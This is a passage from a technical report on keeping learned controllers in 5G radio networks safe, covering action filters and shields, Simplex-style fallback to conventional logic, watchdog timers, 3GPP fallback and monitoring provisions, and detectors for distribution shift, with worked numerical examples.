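Over 1,000 slots, the scheduler served about 4,000 packets without a filter and 2,300 to 2,700 with certificates but no budget. Adding the budget reduced this to about 1,000, because the one-device rule applied in almost every slot. In their summary, Ibrahim and Nordin describe "minimal performance degradation", which doesn't match a fall of three quarters. They set a tight budget to stress the mechanism and suggest looser settings, but report no results for those.

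The budget added no safety in this test, since the version without it also executed only certified schedules. The certificates themselves may reduce packet delivery less than it appears. About 34 percent of device pairs conflict, so a random group of four devices has an 8 percent chance of containing no conflict. The figure of 4,000 therefore appears to include many packets that interference would destroy in a real network.

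The certificate also doesn't guarantee that transmissions will succeed, because the graph records only conflicts between pairs, while interference adds up across all transmitting devices. For example, if each device has signal strength 1, background noise is 0.1 and the required signal-to-interference ratio is 0.5, two devices transmitting together each achieve 1/1.1, or 0.91. With three, each achieves 1/2.1, or 0.48, so all three fail even though the graph shows no conflict.

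The filter in *FAROS* (2026), another controller for network slices, changed 22.6 percent of proposed actions and cut prohibited actions in risky states from 16.8 percent to zero. Any correctly programmed filter would reach zero, because it lets through only the actions its rules allow. Engineers have to measure missed deadlines or failed calls to find out whether those rules protect callers.

### Why limits on the current step are not enough

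An action can satisfy every limit and still lead to a state from which no action is safe. In the worked example, the filter set the shares to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose a major incident then raises the emergency floor to 0.40, as VeriRAN's stress rule does for its low-latency slice. The step limit lets the emergency share rise only to 0.30, so every action breaks a limit.

One remedy is to keep the emergency share at or above 0.30, so that a single step can always raise it to 0.40. The filter would then have chosen 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. Another is to exempt increases in the emergency share, and the cuts to other shares that make room for them, from the step limit. VeriRAN does not have this problem because its step limit of 0.20 allows the rise from 0.25 to 0.40 in one step.

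In general, an action is safe only if every state it might lead to meets the limits and offers at least one further safe action:

$$a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \iff s' \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{ok}} \text{ and } \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s') \neq \varnothing \text{ for every possible next state } s'$$

The definition refers to itself, so software computes the set by elimination. It starts with all states that meet the limits and deletes any state in which every action might lead outside the set. Each deletion can make other states unsafe, so the software repeats the process until there are no more states to delete. Control engineers call the remaining set invariant (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026), meaning that a controller that starts inside it can always stay inside.

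Reinforcement learning researchers call a filter built this way a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the allowed actions by solving a game in which the environment always makes the worst move possible under the model. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open at least three seconds once opened. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could arrive before it can close, whereas a filter that checked only the current level would allow opening it at 98.

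A shield can correct the actions a trained controller proposes, or it can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, even during training. In both cases the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If water could flow in at 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank, and the proof would not apply.

In *Safe RAN control* (2021), Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues at Ericsson Research built a shield that blocks unsafe changes to antenna tilt in a simulated network of 21 cells and 2,000 users. An engineer writes a rule in temporal logic, such as one requiring that coverage and quality never degrade together. The software builds a model from the controller's training data, finds sequences of actions that break the rule and blocks them. The model includes only the measurements used in the rule, which keeps it small but makes it less accurate, a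 problem the researchers left for later work. A model built from data may also miss events that never occurred in training. For some rules, no sequence of actions was safe, and engineers had to relax those rules by trial and error.

### What look-ahead costs in a 10 ms loop

Engineers can do most of the computation in advance and store the results in a table. The live filter then only looks up whether an action is safe, which is fast, but the table grows exponentially with the number of cells. Ten cells with ten load levels each have ten billion combinations.

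An approach that needs less computation looks one step ahead and limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. If each step uses at most a fifth of the remaining margin, the margin never becomes negative. Engineers still have to find a margin for which some action can always meet this condition. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) compares a direct formula with a general-purpose solver for correcting actions that would break such a limit.

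The filter can also plan several steps ahead. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter allows an action only if it finds a path that starts with that action and leads back to a known safe set. Otherwise, it follows the path it stored earlier. Solving a planning problem at every step takes a lot of computation, and the solving time varies, so a fixed deadline is hard to meet. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a neural network propose the whole plan, so the filter only has to check it against the stored one.

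| Method | Tested on | Typical time | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, direct formula (*Exactness Certificates*) | Simulated obstacle avoidance | 0.017 ms | 3.8 ms at worst |
| One step, general solver (same source) | Same | 0.66 ms | 20 ms at worst |
| Current limits, several controllers (Xia and colleagues) | One real cell, four devices | 13.3 ms | Over 100 ms in 10.7% of calls |

A prototype in *dApps* (2025) collects data, computes an action and delivers it inside the base station in about 0.4 ms, which leaves 9.6 ms of a 10 ms loop for the filter. Both one-step methods fit within that time on average, but the solver's worst case takes twice as long as the whole loop. For a scheduler that decides every half millisecond, only the direct formula is fast enough on average, and its worst case is still too slow.

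A filter therefore needs a rule for what to do when it can't finish checking an action in time. Xia and colleagues' software uses an action it has already verified, repeats the last action if that still meets the limits, or applies a conservative baseline. They assume that a safe baseline always exists, and they excluded simulated networks in which no action could deliver the guaranteed rates. That assumption may fail in a disaster that destroys half the sites, so the operator needs a ranking of which limits to give up first.

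Some consequences take too long to appear for a fast filter to plan for them. If a sleeping cell takes two minutes to wake, a filter with 10 ms steps would have to look 12,000 steps ahead. A filter in the slower control loop has seconds to compute, so it is better suited to checking sleep commands. The fast filter can then protect a fixed reserve of capacity.

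## Falling back to conventional logic

An action filter cannot help when the learned controller has crashed and proposes nothing, or when the link to a base station is down and even a sound proposal has no effect. In these cases the network needs to fall back to conventional logic.

### Crashes, late answers, lost links and stale data

Simple timers can detect most of these faults. A watchdog timer counts down from a fixed value and transfers control when it reaches zero. The controller resets it by sending a short message, called a heartbeat, after each complete decision. The part of the program that makes decisions should send the heartbeats, because a separate part could keep sending them while decision-making was stuck. The watchdog should also run on its own processor, so that whatever stops the controller doesn't stop the timer.

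A shorter time limit speeds up the fallback but causes more false alarms. Suppose a controller sends ten heartbeats a second and the network loses one in 100 of them at random. A watchdog that acts after three missing heartbeats in a row will transfer control unnecessarily about six times a week. Waiting for a fourth reduces this to about three times a year but delays the transfer by another 0.1 seconds. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so engineers should set the limit from recorded gaps between heartbeats.

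Radio engineers already use this kind of logic. In 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the overall description of the 5G radio network, a phone declares that it has lost its beam (the focused signal from the base station) if enough failure indications arrive before a timer runs out.

The fastest control loops need a different remedy for late answers, because they leave no time to start the conventional rule after a missed deadline. *When AI has no time to think* (Soldati, Tatino and colleagues, 2026) gives a time budget of 10 to 30 microseconds for link adaptation, the choice of data rate, in mid-band 5G. That budget covers every scheduled user in all the cells that one processing unit serves. Models with 0.5 to 1 million parameters exceeded it on both an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, so the researchers trained a network of about 3,500 parameters to imitate one of about 115,000.

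A smaller model misses the deadline less often, but the base station still has to transmit something when it does. The software can compute the conventional answer every time, store it as the default, and overwrite it only if the model's output arrives before the deadline. This uses extra computing power in every slot, but late or missing model output then only reduces efficiency somewhat.

When a link fails, the base station can't receive an order to change its settings, so risky settings should expire unless the controller renews them. An order to keep a cell asleep might be valid for five minutes, with a renewal every minute. If the renewals stop, the base station wakes the cell itself when the order expires. If waking takes two minutes, the cell could stay out of service for up to seven minutes after the link fails. A shorter validity period reduces this delay but makes brief link faults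 wake cells unnecessarily. If one platform controls 500 cells, its failure could also wake them all at once, so each base station should wake its cell a random few seconds early.

Stale measurements are harder to notice because heartbeats continue to arrive on time. The monitor has to compare the current time with the time each measurement was taken, not the time it arrived, because a faulty collector may keep resending an old value as if it were new.

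Engineers also have to choose what the default does. A factory machine can often stop safely, but a scheduler that stops cuts off every call in the cell. A network's default therefore has to be a working configuration, such as one with all cells awake, antennas at their planned tilt and the emergency slice at or above its floor. Keeping the last settings is reasonable for a few milliseconds, but after several minutes the load may have changed enough to make them dangerous.

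### Why copies of one model share its errors

A traditional protection against failure is to run the same software on three processors and take a majority vote. If one processor breaks, the other two outvote it. But if all three run the same trained model on the same measurements, they produce the same output. If the model underestimates the load from a stadium evacuation, all three processors will choose the same wrong action, and the vote will not catch the error.

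Using diverse models helps with errors that the models do not share, so an operator could commission them from different teams, with different training data and inputs. Two teams that train on the same simulator will probably miss the same evacuation, even if their neural networks are very different. Models that share a single data feed will all go wrong if that feed freezes.

Voting can also produce a bad action from good proposals. Suppose at least one of three neighbouring cells must stay awake, and three models propose the following:

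| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Sleep | Sleep | Awake |
| Model B | Awake | Sleep | Sleep |
| Model C | Sleep | Awake | Sleep |
| Majority for each cell | Sleep | Sleep | Sleep |

Every proposal is safe, but a majority vote on each cell separately switches off all three. The models should instead vote on complete actions, and an action filter should check the result.

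According to the lecture slides *using simplicity to control complexity*, the Boeing 777's flight control system has three parallel channels, each with three different makes of processor. Its software includes a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's. The secondary controller is valuable because it is simpler and better understood, as well as different from the primary one.

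### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) turned this pairing into a general design in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. The design was intended to let engineers upgrade control software while the system was running, and the group demonstrated it on thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, one of the group, later summarised the principle as using simplicity to control complexity.

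The Simplex design combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects between them. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the two controllers have the same interfaces but different code and specifications. In a network, the untrusted controller would be the learned one, built for throughput or energy savings, and the verified one would be conventional logic that only has to keep service within its limits. More recently, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the layer that protects vehicles and robots with learned components while they operate.

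Falling back to conventional logic is attractive because engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. They still need to verify the switching mechanism, the conventional logic and the assumptions about how fast conditions can change. Even a hand-written scheduler that has run for fifteen years without trouble needs verification, because it may never have handled the load that follows a learned controller's failure.

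Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define what engineers have to verify. The recoverable region $\mathcal{R}$ is the largest set of states that satisfies

$$s \in \mathcal{R} \Rightarrow f(s, \beta(s)) \in \mathcal{R} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{R} \cap \mathcal{U} = \varnothing$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the action that the conventional logic takes in state $s$, $f$ gives the next state, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unsafe states. If the conventional logic takes over while the state is inside the region, the state stays inside, and no state in the region is unsafe. This is the same kind of invariant set that a shield uses, except that it is defined for one fixed controller.

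Their example is a wheeled robot whose backup controller brakes. A robot moving at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. At 4 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres. The state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than the stopping distance.

The switch has to act while the system is still in the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues describe three ways to check whether the system could leave that region in the next step. The switch can shrink the region by the furthest the state could move in one step and trigger when the state is outside the smaller region. It can simulate the proposed action, if the system is predictable enough. Or it can compute every state the system might reach and trigger if any of them is outside the region. The first method needs the least computation but triggers earliest,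 because it always assumes the largest possible movement.

### How early the switch must trigger

In a network, the transfer usually takes longer than one control step. The total delay $D$ includes:

- the age of the measurement
- the interval between checks
- any time spent confirming an alarm
- the time to transfer control and apply the first conventional setting.

Let $\text{Reach}(x, D)$ be all the states that the network could pass through in time $D$ after state $x$, whatever the learned controller does and however traffic behaves within its assumed limits. The condition is then

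$$\text{Reach}(x, D) \subseteq \mathcal{R} \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ at which the switch triggers}$$

Whenever the switch triggers, the conventional logic must still be able to recover from the worst state the system could reach during the total delay.

Suppose the queue of emergency data in a cell may not exceed 100 kilobytes (kB). Under the worst decisions it can grow by 200 kB a second, and it grows by another 10 kB after takeover, before the conventional logic brings it under control. The recoverable region therefore ends at 90 kB, and the switch must trigger at a queue length of

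$$\theta = 100 - 10 - 200D$$

| Total delay | Growth during the delay | Switch triggers at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 30 kB | 60 kB |
| 0.25 s | 50 kB | 40 kB |
| 0.40 s | 80 kB | 10 kB |
| 0.45 s | 90 kB | 0 kB |

Beyond 0.45 seconds, no threshold works, because even an empty queue could overflow before the conventional logic gains control.

Confirming an alarm can easily add 0.25 seconds of delay. To prevent false alarms, engineers might make the monitor wait for two more reports, 125 milliseconds apart. If the total delay was 0.15 seconds, it rises to 0.4 seconds, and the threshold falls from 60 to 10 kB. That is about seven full-sized packets, so an ordinary burst of data would cause a false alarm and trigger the switch.

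The calculation also depends on the assumed growth rate. If a disaster doubles the rate to 400 kB a second, a switch that starts at 60 kB and takes 0.15 seconds leaves the conventional logic with a queue of 120 kB, which is already above the limit. Engineers need to derive the rate from the maximum traffic the cell can admit, because past measurements may not include the highest possible rate.

An overcautious estimate of the recoverable region is also a problem, because the switch then triggers when the learned controller could safely have continued. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this problem for a delivery robot. Regions are computed in advance for different conditions, and the switch combines the ones that fit the current situation. The switch can also choose between several verified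 controllers, for example to recover faster. A network could similarly keep one conventional rule for overload and another for the loss of a neighbouring site.

In tests that included a real robot, the switching software took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. That would be fast enough for most control loops on a near-real-time RIC, but the worst case is too slow for a base station's scheduler.

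Some designs blend the two controllers instead of switching between them:

$$C = W_1 C_{\text{learned}} + W_2 C_{\text{conventional}}$$

Simplex gives one controller a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, then swaps them. The method in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy* changes the weights gradually, which makes the transfer smoother. Jäger and colleagues caution that blended control is harder to prove safe, partly because the two outputs can cancel each other. If one controller moves users from cell A to cell B while the other moves them back, an equal blend leaves cell A overloaded.

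Open RAN platforms already have a weaker form of fallback. Belter and Głąbowski report that existing mechanisms for resolving conflicts between applications may restore earlier settings after detecting worse performance. These mechanisms act only after users have felt the problem, and the earlier settings may no longer suit the load. Simplex is meant to act before service fails, and its conventional logic computes new settings for current conditions. But Belter and Głąbowski point out that Simplex is harder to apply to a network than to a single robot, because control is spread across many places and the controllers depend on one another.

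### Giving control back

In traditional Simplex designs, the verified controller stayed active permanently after a switch. In a network with thousands of cells, every false alarm would then disable learned control until an engineer intervened. Operators will probably want some cells to return to learned control automatically, and the rule for returning has to be stricter than the rule for switching away.

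In the queue example, suppose that the switch triggers at 60 kB and control returns as soon as the queue is back at 60 kB. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, the queue reaches 90 kB before takeover. Suppose it peaks at 100 kB after another 0.1 seconds, and the conventional logic then drains it at 100 kB a second, returning it to 60 kB in 0.4 seconds. If the learned controller is still making the same mistake, the cycle repeats every 0.65 seconds, or about 90 times a minute. The queue never exceeds its limit, but changing some settings that often, such as handover thresholds, would do harm.

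Hysteresis means using different thresholds for leaving and returning. If control returned only at 20 kB, small fluctuations around 60 kB would no longer cause switching. A persistent fault would still cause it about 48 times a minute, so the conventional logic also needs to keep control for a minimum time, perhaps ten minutes. Jäger and colleagues note a further reason from control theory, which is that the disturbance from one switch needs time to die down before the next. After several fallbacks in a day, the software should stop returning control until an engineer has found the cause.

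Phan and colleagues tested two rules for returning control to the learned controller. For a simulated pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the switch simulated that controller a number of steps ahead and returned control if nothing in the simulation would trigger another fallback. For the wheeled robot, it returned control once the state was a set distance from the switching boundary. The exact number of steps and distance made little difference in their experiments. A network operator shouldn't rely on that finding, because looking ahead in a network means predicting what thousands of users will do. Phan and colleagues also assume that the controllers can observe the complete state, which a RAN controller can't.

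Their design also retrains the neural network while the conventional logic is in control. In shadow mode, the software records the neural network's proposed actions without applying them. It simulates the next step under each action and gives a large negative reward to any that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

A comparison on the pendulum supports this use of penalties. One group of controllers trained with a filter that replaced each bad action and learned from the replacement, while the other learned from their own bad actions, with a penalty. From 1,000 random starting positions, the first group proposed an unrecoverable action every time, and the second never did. A controller that learns only from corrected actions gets no evidence that its own proposals were wrong. This was one simple task, but engineers who train a network controller behind a filter should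 check for the same effect with the filter removed.

For emergency traffic, immediate return after retraining seems unwise, because the operator should first rerun its stored tests on the new version.

### What 3GPP specifies for the radio interface

3GPP has standardised a limited form of fallback for AI functions on the link between phones and base stations. Its current specifications cover beam management, channel prediction and positioning. They do not provide a fallback for an xApp that puts cells to sleep. 3GPP treats the algorithms and models for AI in the wider radio access network as outside its scope.

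The word "fallback" comes from the preparatory study. 3GPP's *TR 38.843 V1.2.0* (2023), a draft of that study, lists "fallback to non-AI/ML operation", which means that the function stops relying on the model's output. The draft considers several ways to decide when to fall back. The network could decide, with or without a request from the phone. The phone could also decide, either under rules set by the network or on its own, and might not report the decision. The draft is not binding, since 3GPP's technical reports contain no mandatory requirements.

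The specification that followed gives the phone much less freedom. It distinguishes functions that the phone supports, functions that are applicable (the phone is ready to run them) and functions that are activated, terms that 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) defines. For a model that runs on the phone, 3GPP describes this sequence:

1. The phone tells the base station which AI functions it supports.
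2. The base station sends a configuration, which may include information about conditions on the network side.
3. The phone reports which functions are applicable under those conditions. Some then start automatically, and others wait for a command.
4. If an active function stops being applicable, the phone can report the change, but it does not switch the function off by itself.
5. The base station "should deactivate or release" the function.

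3GPP uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. The description also sets no deadline for the base station's response. If the phone's report is lost on a weak uplink, the base station may not learn that the function no longer applies. A vendor that needs a guarantee therefore has to add a time limit and test it.

The base station also manages poor performance. According to 3GPP, it starts the monitoring of a model on the phone and decides how to respond, using either raw measurements or performance figures from the phone. The same principles apply to channel prediction. When the model runs in the base station, the base station does its own monitoring and does not tell the phone what it decides.

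*AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025) describes how a base station might respond to bad channel predictions. The phone compares predicted and measured channels and sends a one-bit warning after a set number of bad results in a row. The network can then send a small update to the model, restore a previous version or return immediately to conventional channel reports. 3GPP's overall description does not include this choice of responses.

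For emergency traffic, the network should return to conventional reports before repairing the model. Huang and colleagues put the usual interval between channel reports at 40 to 160 milliseconds. If the phone made one check per report and needed three bad results, the warning alone would take 120 to 480 milliseconds. In the queue example, a 480-millisecond delay would leave no usable threshold.

Fallback is harder when a model is split between two devices. 3GPP is working on a scheme in which a neural network on the phone compresses channel data and another in the base station decodes it. If one side returned to conventional reports before the other, the base station would misread the data, so both have to switch at the same time. The planned work includes signalling for fallback and for keeping the two halves' versions matched.

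3GPP also uses "fallback" for moving emergency services to 4G equipment when the 5G network doesn't support them. Like the slow switch between carriers in the Optus outage, that transfer changes which equipment carries the call and doesn't involve AI.

### Whether the conventional logic will be ready

Falling back assumes that the conventional logic still works, which is far from certain after two years of learned control. The operator may have added cells that the old rules do not include, and the staff who understood those rules may have left. Some conventional logic also depends on recent data. For example, a rule for choosing data rates may keep a running correction based on which packets got through, and that correction goes out of date while the rule is off.

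One remedy is to run the conventional logic all the time on live measurements and discard its output. This keeps its internal values current and reveals crashes, but only a drill that transfers real control to the logic can show whether it can control the network.

Frequent drills greatly reduce the time a fallback stays broken without anyone noticing. Suppose a fault that disables the fallback appears on average once every two years and only a drill reveals it. With yearly drills, the fallback is broken about 21 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent with monthly drills. Operators can limit the risk to callers by drilling one area at a time and making test emergency calls immediately before and after the transfer. Some drills have to take place at busy hours, because a successful transfer at 3 a.m. is weak evidence that one would succeed during the evening peak.

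**Growth in traffic is a less obvious problem.** In the trials in the United States and Japan, learned schedulers increased capacity by about 10 percent. Suppose a cell can carry 100 units of traffic under conventional logic and 110 under learned control. In a simple queueing model, the average delay is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{load}}$$

At a load of 95, fallback reduces the spare capacity from 15 units to 5 and triples the delay. If the operator has let the load grow to 105, the queue under conventional logic grows without limit. Push-to-talk would still have priority, but readings from a home heart monitor would wait in the queue with the other traffic.

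The operator therefore has to either plan for the load the conventional logic can carry or decide in advance which traffic to drop. Planning for the lower capacity gives up part of the benefit of learned control. The operator could still offer faster service or save energy, but couldn't use the extra 10 percent to postpone building new sites.

Heavier traffic also lowers the switching threshold. If the emergency queue grows by 40 kB instead of 10 kB after takeover, the threshold for a 0.15-second delay falls from 60 kB to 30 kB. Engineers should recalculate the threshold whenever traffic or the conventional logic changes.

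**A disaster can disable both the AI controller and its conventional fallback.** If they share a server, a power supply or a data feed, one fault can stop both, so engineers can't estimate the risk of losing both by multiplying their separate failure probabilities. Running the conventional logic in the base station, on battery power and local measurements, removes some of these shared points of failure.

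Falling back to conventional logic doesn't remove the effect of physical damage. A recoverable region that engineers calculated for an intact network may be wrong once three sites are down. They can calculate separate regions for common patterns of damage, or set the operating envelope to require fallback as soon as sites begin to fail, while the conventional logic still has a good chance of coping.

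Many cells may also fall back together, because they run the same model and face the same unfamiliar conditions. A transfer to conventional logic that works for one cell may fail for 500 if they all wake neighbouring cells and exchange messages at the same time. Load tests of the fallback should reproduce the busiest recorded hour, with several sites missing and every controller failing at once. Testers should cause the failures in different ways, by stopping the software, delaying its output, cutting the link and freezing the measurements.

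Engineers also use these tests to set the threshold in the switching condition. If they assumed a delay of 0.15 seconds but the slowest of 200 test transfers took 0.3 seconds, the threshold has to fall from 60 kB to at most 30 kB, and perhaps lower because the true worst case may be slower still.

Some disasters will push the network outside the recoverable region whichever controller is running, and Simplex then gives no guarantee. For those cases, the base station can store one fixed configuration that needs no controller. In this configuration, it transmits at full planned coverage, gives emergency traffic priority access to capacity, and signals ordinary phones to delay connecting.

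## Detecting that the controller has left familiar conditions

A controller can run on time, with fresh measurements, in conditions that its training did not cover. Timers can reveal a crash or old measurements but not this problem, so the network also needs a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the controller as it runs and determines whether it may keep acting.

Engineers call a difference between training conditions and live conditions distribution shift. If $x$ is what the controller observes and $y$ is what happens next, the data follow

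$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

A change in $P(x)$ means the controller meets situations that were rare or absent in training, such as the load pattern of a stadium evacuation. A change in $P(y \mid x)$ means familiar situations now have different consequences. For example, new software may make a neighbouring cell refuse some handovers, so a threshold that used to relieve a busy cell stops working even though the load and signal reports look the same.

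Shifts also differ in speed. A failed site changes conditions within seconds, while a new housing estate changes them over months. A monitor that keeps updating its reference data with recent measurements can miss slow shifts, because each day looks much like the one before. The reference data should therefore stay fixed until engineers have retrained and retested the controller.

A monitor can look for a shift in the controller's inputs, in the accuracy of its predictions or in the service that users receive.

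### Inputs that look unlike the training data

A standard score for unfamiliar inputs is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the training data, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each measurement varies and which ones rise and fall together. The monitor raises an alarm when $D^2$ exceeds a threshold.

A cell's load and its number of connected phones might have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ is 4.2. If the load is two above and the number of phones two below, $D^2$ is 80, because that combination hardly ever occurred in training. With two normally distributed measurements, a threshold of 18.4 gives one false alarm in 10,000 readings. The second combination is far above that threshold, although neither measurement is unusual by itself.

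A monitor that checks only the controller's inputs can raise an alarm at the first unusual reading, before the controller acts on it. It cannot detect a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of outcomes for a given input, or determine whether an unfamiliar input will cause harm.

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RANPilot*, used a different score on a 5G test bed. They compared each new sample with every training sample and kept the highest cosine similarity:

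$$\max_i \frac{x \cdot x_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert x_i \rVert}$$

In one study, most traffic still resembled the training data after a cell was added, but 8 percent of it had a cosine similarity below 0.7. On that traffic, the error of a throughput prediction model rose above 10 megabits a second. The study used the similarity score to explain failures afterwards, not to trigger a fallback, so it reports no alarm rates. Cosine similarity also compares only the proportions between measurements. Unless engineers standardise the data first, a reading in which every load has tripled still gets the maximum score of 1.

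The test bed also ran a learned anomaly detector, which misclassified ordinary interference from the new cell as a fault, and its accuracy fell to between 30 and 50 percent. A trained model that monitors a controller can therefore fail at the same time as the controller, which is a good reason to prefer a monitor that uses a simple formula.

Retraining on new data took 29 minutes for the throughput model and 20 for the anomaly detector. But an operator knows when it will add a cell, so it can switch to conventional logic beforehand instead of waiting for an alarm. Yu and colleagues also shortened the recovery by 85 to 94 percent by emulating the new layout and adapting the models before the change.

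### Predictions that prove wrong

Many controllers rely on predictions that the network can later check, such as a cell's load in the next minute. One bad prediction means little, so the monitor accumulates errors over time. The usual method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, use in this form:

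$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + S_t - \mu_0 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right), \qquad \text{alarm when } G_t > h$$

$S_t$ is the measured error at time $t$, $\mu_0$ is the average error in normal operation, $\delta$ is the smallest increase worth detecting, and $h$ is the alarm threshold. In normal operation the sum tends to fall, and the floor at zero stops a long period of low error from cancelling out later errors.

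Suppose the normal error is 10, $\delta$ is 4 and $h$ is 18. After a shift, the errors are 16, 17, 11, 16 and 20. Each error adds its excess over 12 (10 + $\delta/2$) to a running sum, which goes 4, 9, 8, 12, 20 and triggers an alarm when it passes $h$ at the fifth reading. A rule that requires three errors in a row above 15 would not have triggered yet, because the 11 reset its count.

An error monitor can detect a change in $P(y \mid x)$, but only after the outcome is known. For a forecast of the next minute's load, that takes at least a minute.

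Darabi and colleagues found a way to check sooner in a system that estimates the radio channel. Phones transmit pilots, which are signals the base station knows in advance. The monitor hides 6 of the 24 groups of pilots from the neural network, has it estimate the channel there from the other 18, and compares the result with what the base station received. Hiding them is essential because scoring an estimator on pilots it has already used can mislead. Scores calculated that way favoured the conventional method in 129 of 130 test conditions, although the neural network was better in 40 of them.

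A controller trained by Q-learning also estimates its future reward, and this estimate can be checked. The training rule calculates the estimate's error after one step, and engineers could feed the size of that error into a CUSUM test. But if the reward counts only delivered data, the test will not detect that emergency calls are failing.

### Service that gets worse

The most direct monitor measures the service itself, separately for each class of traffic $k$:

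$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i^{(k)} \ge \theta_k$$

$F_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if the $i$-th of the last $n$ calls or packets in the class failed or was late, and 0 otherwise. The alarm suggested by the Optus outage, five failures among the last ten emergency calls in a region, has this form with $n = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$.

A service monitor needs no model of the controller and responds to harm from any cause. Its warning comes last, after some users have already had bad service. Engineers can gain time by reacting before the limit is reached. In VeriRAN, the slice controller described earlier, one of the two agents gives low-latency traffic more capacity when that traffic's delay approaches 10 ms.

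Service figures also vary for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as interference. For comparison, Darabi and colleagues included a trigger based on failed data blocks, which fired periodically even when the radio conditions had not changed.

### Monitoring of AI channel prediction in 3GPP Release 19

Channel prediction is one of the few learned functions for which 3GPP has standardised monitoring. The phone forecasts the radio channel a few milliseconds ahead, so that the base station doesn't have to rely on an old report. The quality measure is the squared generalized cosine similarity (SGCS):

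$$\text{SGCS} = \frac{|\tilde{w}^{H} w|^2}{\lVert \tilde{w} \rVert^2 \, \lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Here $w$ is the vector of antenna weights suited to the actual channel, $\tilde{w}$ is the vector suited to the predicted channel, and $H$ denotes the conjugate transpose. The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An angle of 20 degrees gives 0.88.

Huang and colleagues describe three monitoring modes for Release 19, the 3GPP release completed in 2025. The specification texts support them to different degrees.

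| Mode | What the phone sends | Support in 3GPP's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A one-bit flag after $N$ poor results in a row | None in the clause on prediction accuracy |
| Type 2 | The predicted and the measured channel, so that the base station can compute the SGCS | General: the phone can send measurement reports |
| Type 3 | The SGCS value, for example in 8 bits | Specific, but with 4 bits |

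*Physical layer procedures for data* (2025), a draft that 3GPP had not yet approved, assigns one code to all SGCS values up to 0.3 and the other codes to steps of 0.05. The draft also appears to have the phone score its last measured channel in the same way. That would give the base station a useful baseline, because a prediction that scores no better than the old measurement adds nothing.

The monitoring rules in 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, described earlier, provide the general support for Type 2. Another difference is that Huang and colleagues place the model in the phone or the base station, while 3GPP supports channel prediction only with a model in the phone.

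Even if another specification defines the one-bit flag, a rule that requires $N$ consecutive poor results is slow to catch a model that fails intermittently. If half of a failing model's results are poor, independently of one another, and $N$ is 5, the flag is raised after 62 checks on average. With one check per channel report, every 40 to 160 ms, that takes 2.5 to 10 seconds. For beam prediction, 3GPP instead has the phone report how many of its latest predictions were accurate, meaning that at least one of the best measured beams was among those predicted. A single report covering about a dozen predictions would reveal a model that is wrong half the time.

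For learned functions beyond the radio link, such as energy saving, load balancing and handover control, ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025) includes use cases for evaluating a model while it is running and triggering an update.

### False alarms per day

A controller with a 100 ms loop makes 864,000 decisions a day. If the monitor checks each one and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000, it causes about 86 needless switches to conventional logic a day in one cell. An operator with 1,000 cells would have about 86,000 a day.

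Requiring several alarms in a row seems to solve the problem. If false alarms are independent, the chance of two in succession is one in 100 million, or about one needless switch every 116 days. But successive readings are rarely independent. A lorry parked in front of an antenna disturbs every reading until it leaves, and many measurements are averages over overlapping periods. Suppose that one false alarm in 10,000 readings is still the overall rate, but that each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another:

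| Alarms required in a row | Added delay | Needless switches if independent | Needless switches if clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 86 a day | 43 a day |
| 2 | 0.1 s | One every 116 days | 22 a day |
| 3 | 0.2 s | One every 3,200 years | 11 a day |
| 5 | 0.4 s | Practically never | 2.7 a day |

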